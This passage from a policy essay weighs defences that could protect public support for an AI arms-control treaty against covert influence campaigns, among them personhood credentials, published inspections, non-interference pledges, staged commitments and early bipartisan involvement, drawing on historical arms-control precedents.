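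The YouTube test also measured only whether viewers recognised a technique, not whether their opinions became harder to change. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games and concluded that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true or false. Such suspicion would hurt a treaty that relies on voters believing inspectors. And a lesson about scapegoating does not protect people against an accurate story about electricity bills from someone posing as a neighbour.

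### Proof that an account belongs to a person

One operator can run thousands of AI-controlled accounts only if platforms cannot tell which accounts belong to real people. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to fix this. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that someone is real and give them a single digital credential. The person could use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one. Each site would see a different code for the same person, so sites could not combine their records to track them. Each person could open only a limited number of accounts.

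No large platform has tested this against an influence campaign. South Korea tried a cruder method in 2007, when a law made large websites verify the identity of everyone who posted. A government study found that the share of abusive comments fell only from 13.9 to 13.0 per cent. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company, and the constitutional court struck the law down the next year. The newer design is meant to avoid storing such data, but the issuer still has to check people somehow. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop in March 2024.

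People can also rent out their credentials. Traders in China were reportedly selling World credentials for about $30 each in 2023. At that price, 10,000 would cost $300,000, far less than the nearly $10 million RT is accused of sending to a company in Tennessee. Credentials would at least make large swarms slower to build, but they would shut out people who have no documents or who distrust every issuer. A credential also doesn't show who is paying its holder.

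### Verification that the public can see

Other defences belong in the agreement. The most useful would probably be inspections with results that ordinary voters can read, because the results could rebut claims that the other side is cheating. An AI agreement could make public how many data centres each country declared, how many visits inspectors made and what they found, while keeping companies' code secret. Under New START, the State Department similarly published regular counts of the nuclear warheads and launchers each side had deployed.

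Outsiders have also had a role in arms control before. In 1986 a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site to show that such equipment could detect secret tests. In September 1987 three members of Congress visited a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Reagan administration called a treaty violation, and two years later the Soviet Union admitted that it was one. Openness therefore rightly helps an agreement only if the parties comply.

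In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, and the inspection body never worked in Iraq again. China would raise this case in any negotiation. No study appears to have measured whether published results make voters more willing to support a treaty.

### A promise not to run covert campaigns

Each government could promise not to use hidden accounts, agents or payments to influence the other country's decision on the agreement. Open lobbying and state media would stay legal, and the promise would not restrict any private person's speech. It would also give an American president a reason to check what the Pentagon is doing. A lack of such oversight was the problem with the military's campaign against Chinese vaccines.

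The precedents for promises not to interfere are discouraging. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, Moscow promised not to spread propaganda against the American political order or shelter groups that wanted to overthrow it. In 1935 the Communist International met in Moscow with American communists present. When Washington protested, the Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for that organisation. A modern government could say the same of a private contractor, so a new promise would have to cover contractors explicitly.

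A promise against hacking worked somewhat better. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye counted about 60 break-ins a month by China-based groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline had begun a year before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of violating it.

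A promise not to run influence campaigns would also give forgers a reason to fake a breach. Soviet Russia had promised Britain in 1921 not to spread hostile propaganda, so the forged Zinoviev letter looked like proof of bad faith. A third country that opposed an AI treaty could fake a Chinese campaign to make Beijing appear to have broken its promise. A suspected breach should therefore lead to consultation, with withdrawal allowed only after an agreed investigation.

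### A joint channel for complaints

Governments need a channel for consultation. In the 1980s the Soviet press spread the false story that the American military had created the AIDS virus. American officials complained directly and warned that cooperation on AIDS research was at risk. In 1987 leading Soviet scientists disowned the story, and it became much rarer in Soviet media. The complaint worked because Moscow wanted that cooperation and Washington could withhold it.

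The other precedent is less encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a secure line between them to cover cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 Obama used it to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the vote. The warning may have deterred Russia from worse interference, such as tampering with voting systems, but nobody outside its government knows whether it had planned any.

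The United States and China already have an agreed channel for AI incidents, and they could extend it to suspected covert campaigns without a treaty. Each complaint would need some evidence, which might reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it. Both governments would probably save the channel for serious cases.

### Commitments in stages

An agreement can start with small steps and tighten once each side has seen the other comply. An AI agreement might begin with reporting incidents, move on to declaring data centres and only then limit training runs. A false accusation in the first year would put little at risk, and by the third year each side's public would have a record of compliance to weigh against one.

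The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the best precedent. It started with a freeze and scheduled a 50 per cent cut by the end of the 1990s. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying the treaty again, so opponents get fewer chances to block tighter limits. In an AI treaty, this feature would invite the objection that senators were approving future limits they had not seen.

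Carrying out an agreement in stages also takes time, and an election can fall before the last stage. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted most sanctions only after inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps, and it scheduled further relief for later years. Trump withdrew the United States before most of those dates arrived.

### Support from both parties before signature

Senators who have helped shape a treaty are harder to turn against it. Woodrow Wilson took no senior Republican senator to the Paris peace talks in 1919, and the Treaty of Versailles fell seven votes short in the Senate in March 1920. In 1945 Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator, helped negotiate the UN Charter, which passed by 89 votes to 2. From 1985 senators from both parties followed the arms talks in Geneva, and the INF Treaty later passed easily.

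These cases also differ in many other ways. The Charter came at the end of a world war, and Reagan was a Republican whom hawks trusted. Early involvement plausibly helps secure a comfortable vote, but three treaties are too few to prove it. Senators also demand concessions for their support. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities while seeking Republican votes for New START, but Jon Kyl, the Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

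### Which routes stay open

The table sets these defences against the ways in which a campaign could wear down support for AI restrictions.

| How support can be lost | Most promising defence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Changing average opinion | Platform duties and personhood credentials | A popular chatbot that a state controls |
| Making the treaty a party issue | Involving both parties early | Party leaders who choose to fight over it |
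| Turning a few senators | Polls in single states, fast official exposure | Real voters' anger that operators only amplify |
| Discouraging activists | None with evidence behind it | Nearly everything |
| Forging messages to officials | Checking that each sender is a constituent | Rented or stolen identities |
| Recruiting officials and experts | FARA and bribery law | Payments that surface years later |
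| Claims that the other side cheats | Published inspections and a joint channel | Sites that inspectors cannot visit |

Most of these defences do not cover material planted for chatbots. Such material seems to exploit a lack of reliable sources, which negotiators could remedy cheaply. A government could publish a plain explanation of every clause on the day it releases the treaty, and invite lawyers and scientists to publish their own. Nobody has tested whether this changes chatbots' answers.

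Activists have the least protection. The New York Times documented the Russian accounts that attacked Linda Sarsour, but only five years after the Women's March, too late to help the movement. Platforms can remove threats, but they can't easily stop large numbers of accounts from posting insults when each account stays within the rules. Movement leaders could agree in advance to check damaging claims about one another privately before reacting in public. This would cost nothing and wouldn't require a government.

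None of these defences will stop a campaign from amplifying true complaints either, because a government that blocked the complaints would have to silence the people who first made them. If a campaign tells Ohio voters that a treaty would let foreign officials see American companies' code, and the text is unclear on that point, exposing the operators would not answer the objection. Negotiators can answer it by fixing the clause or explaining it.
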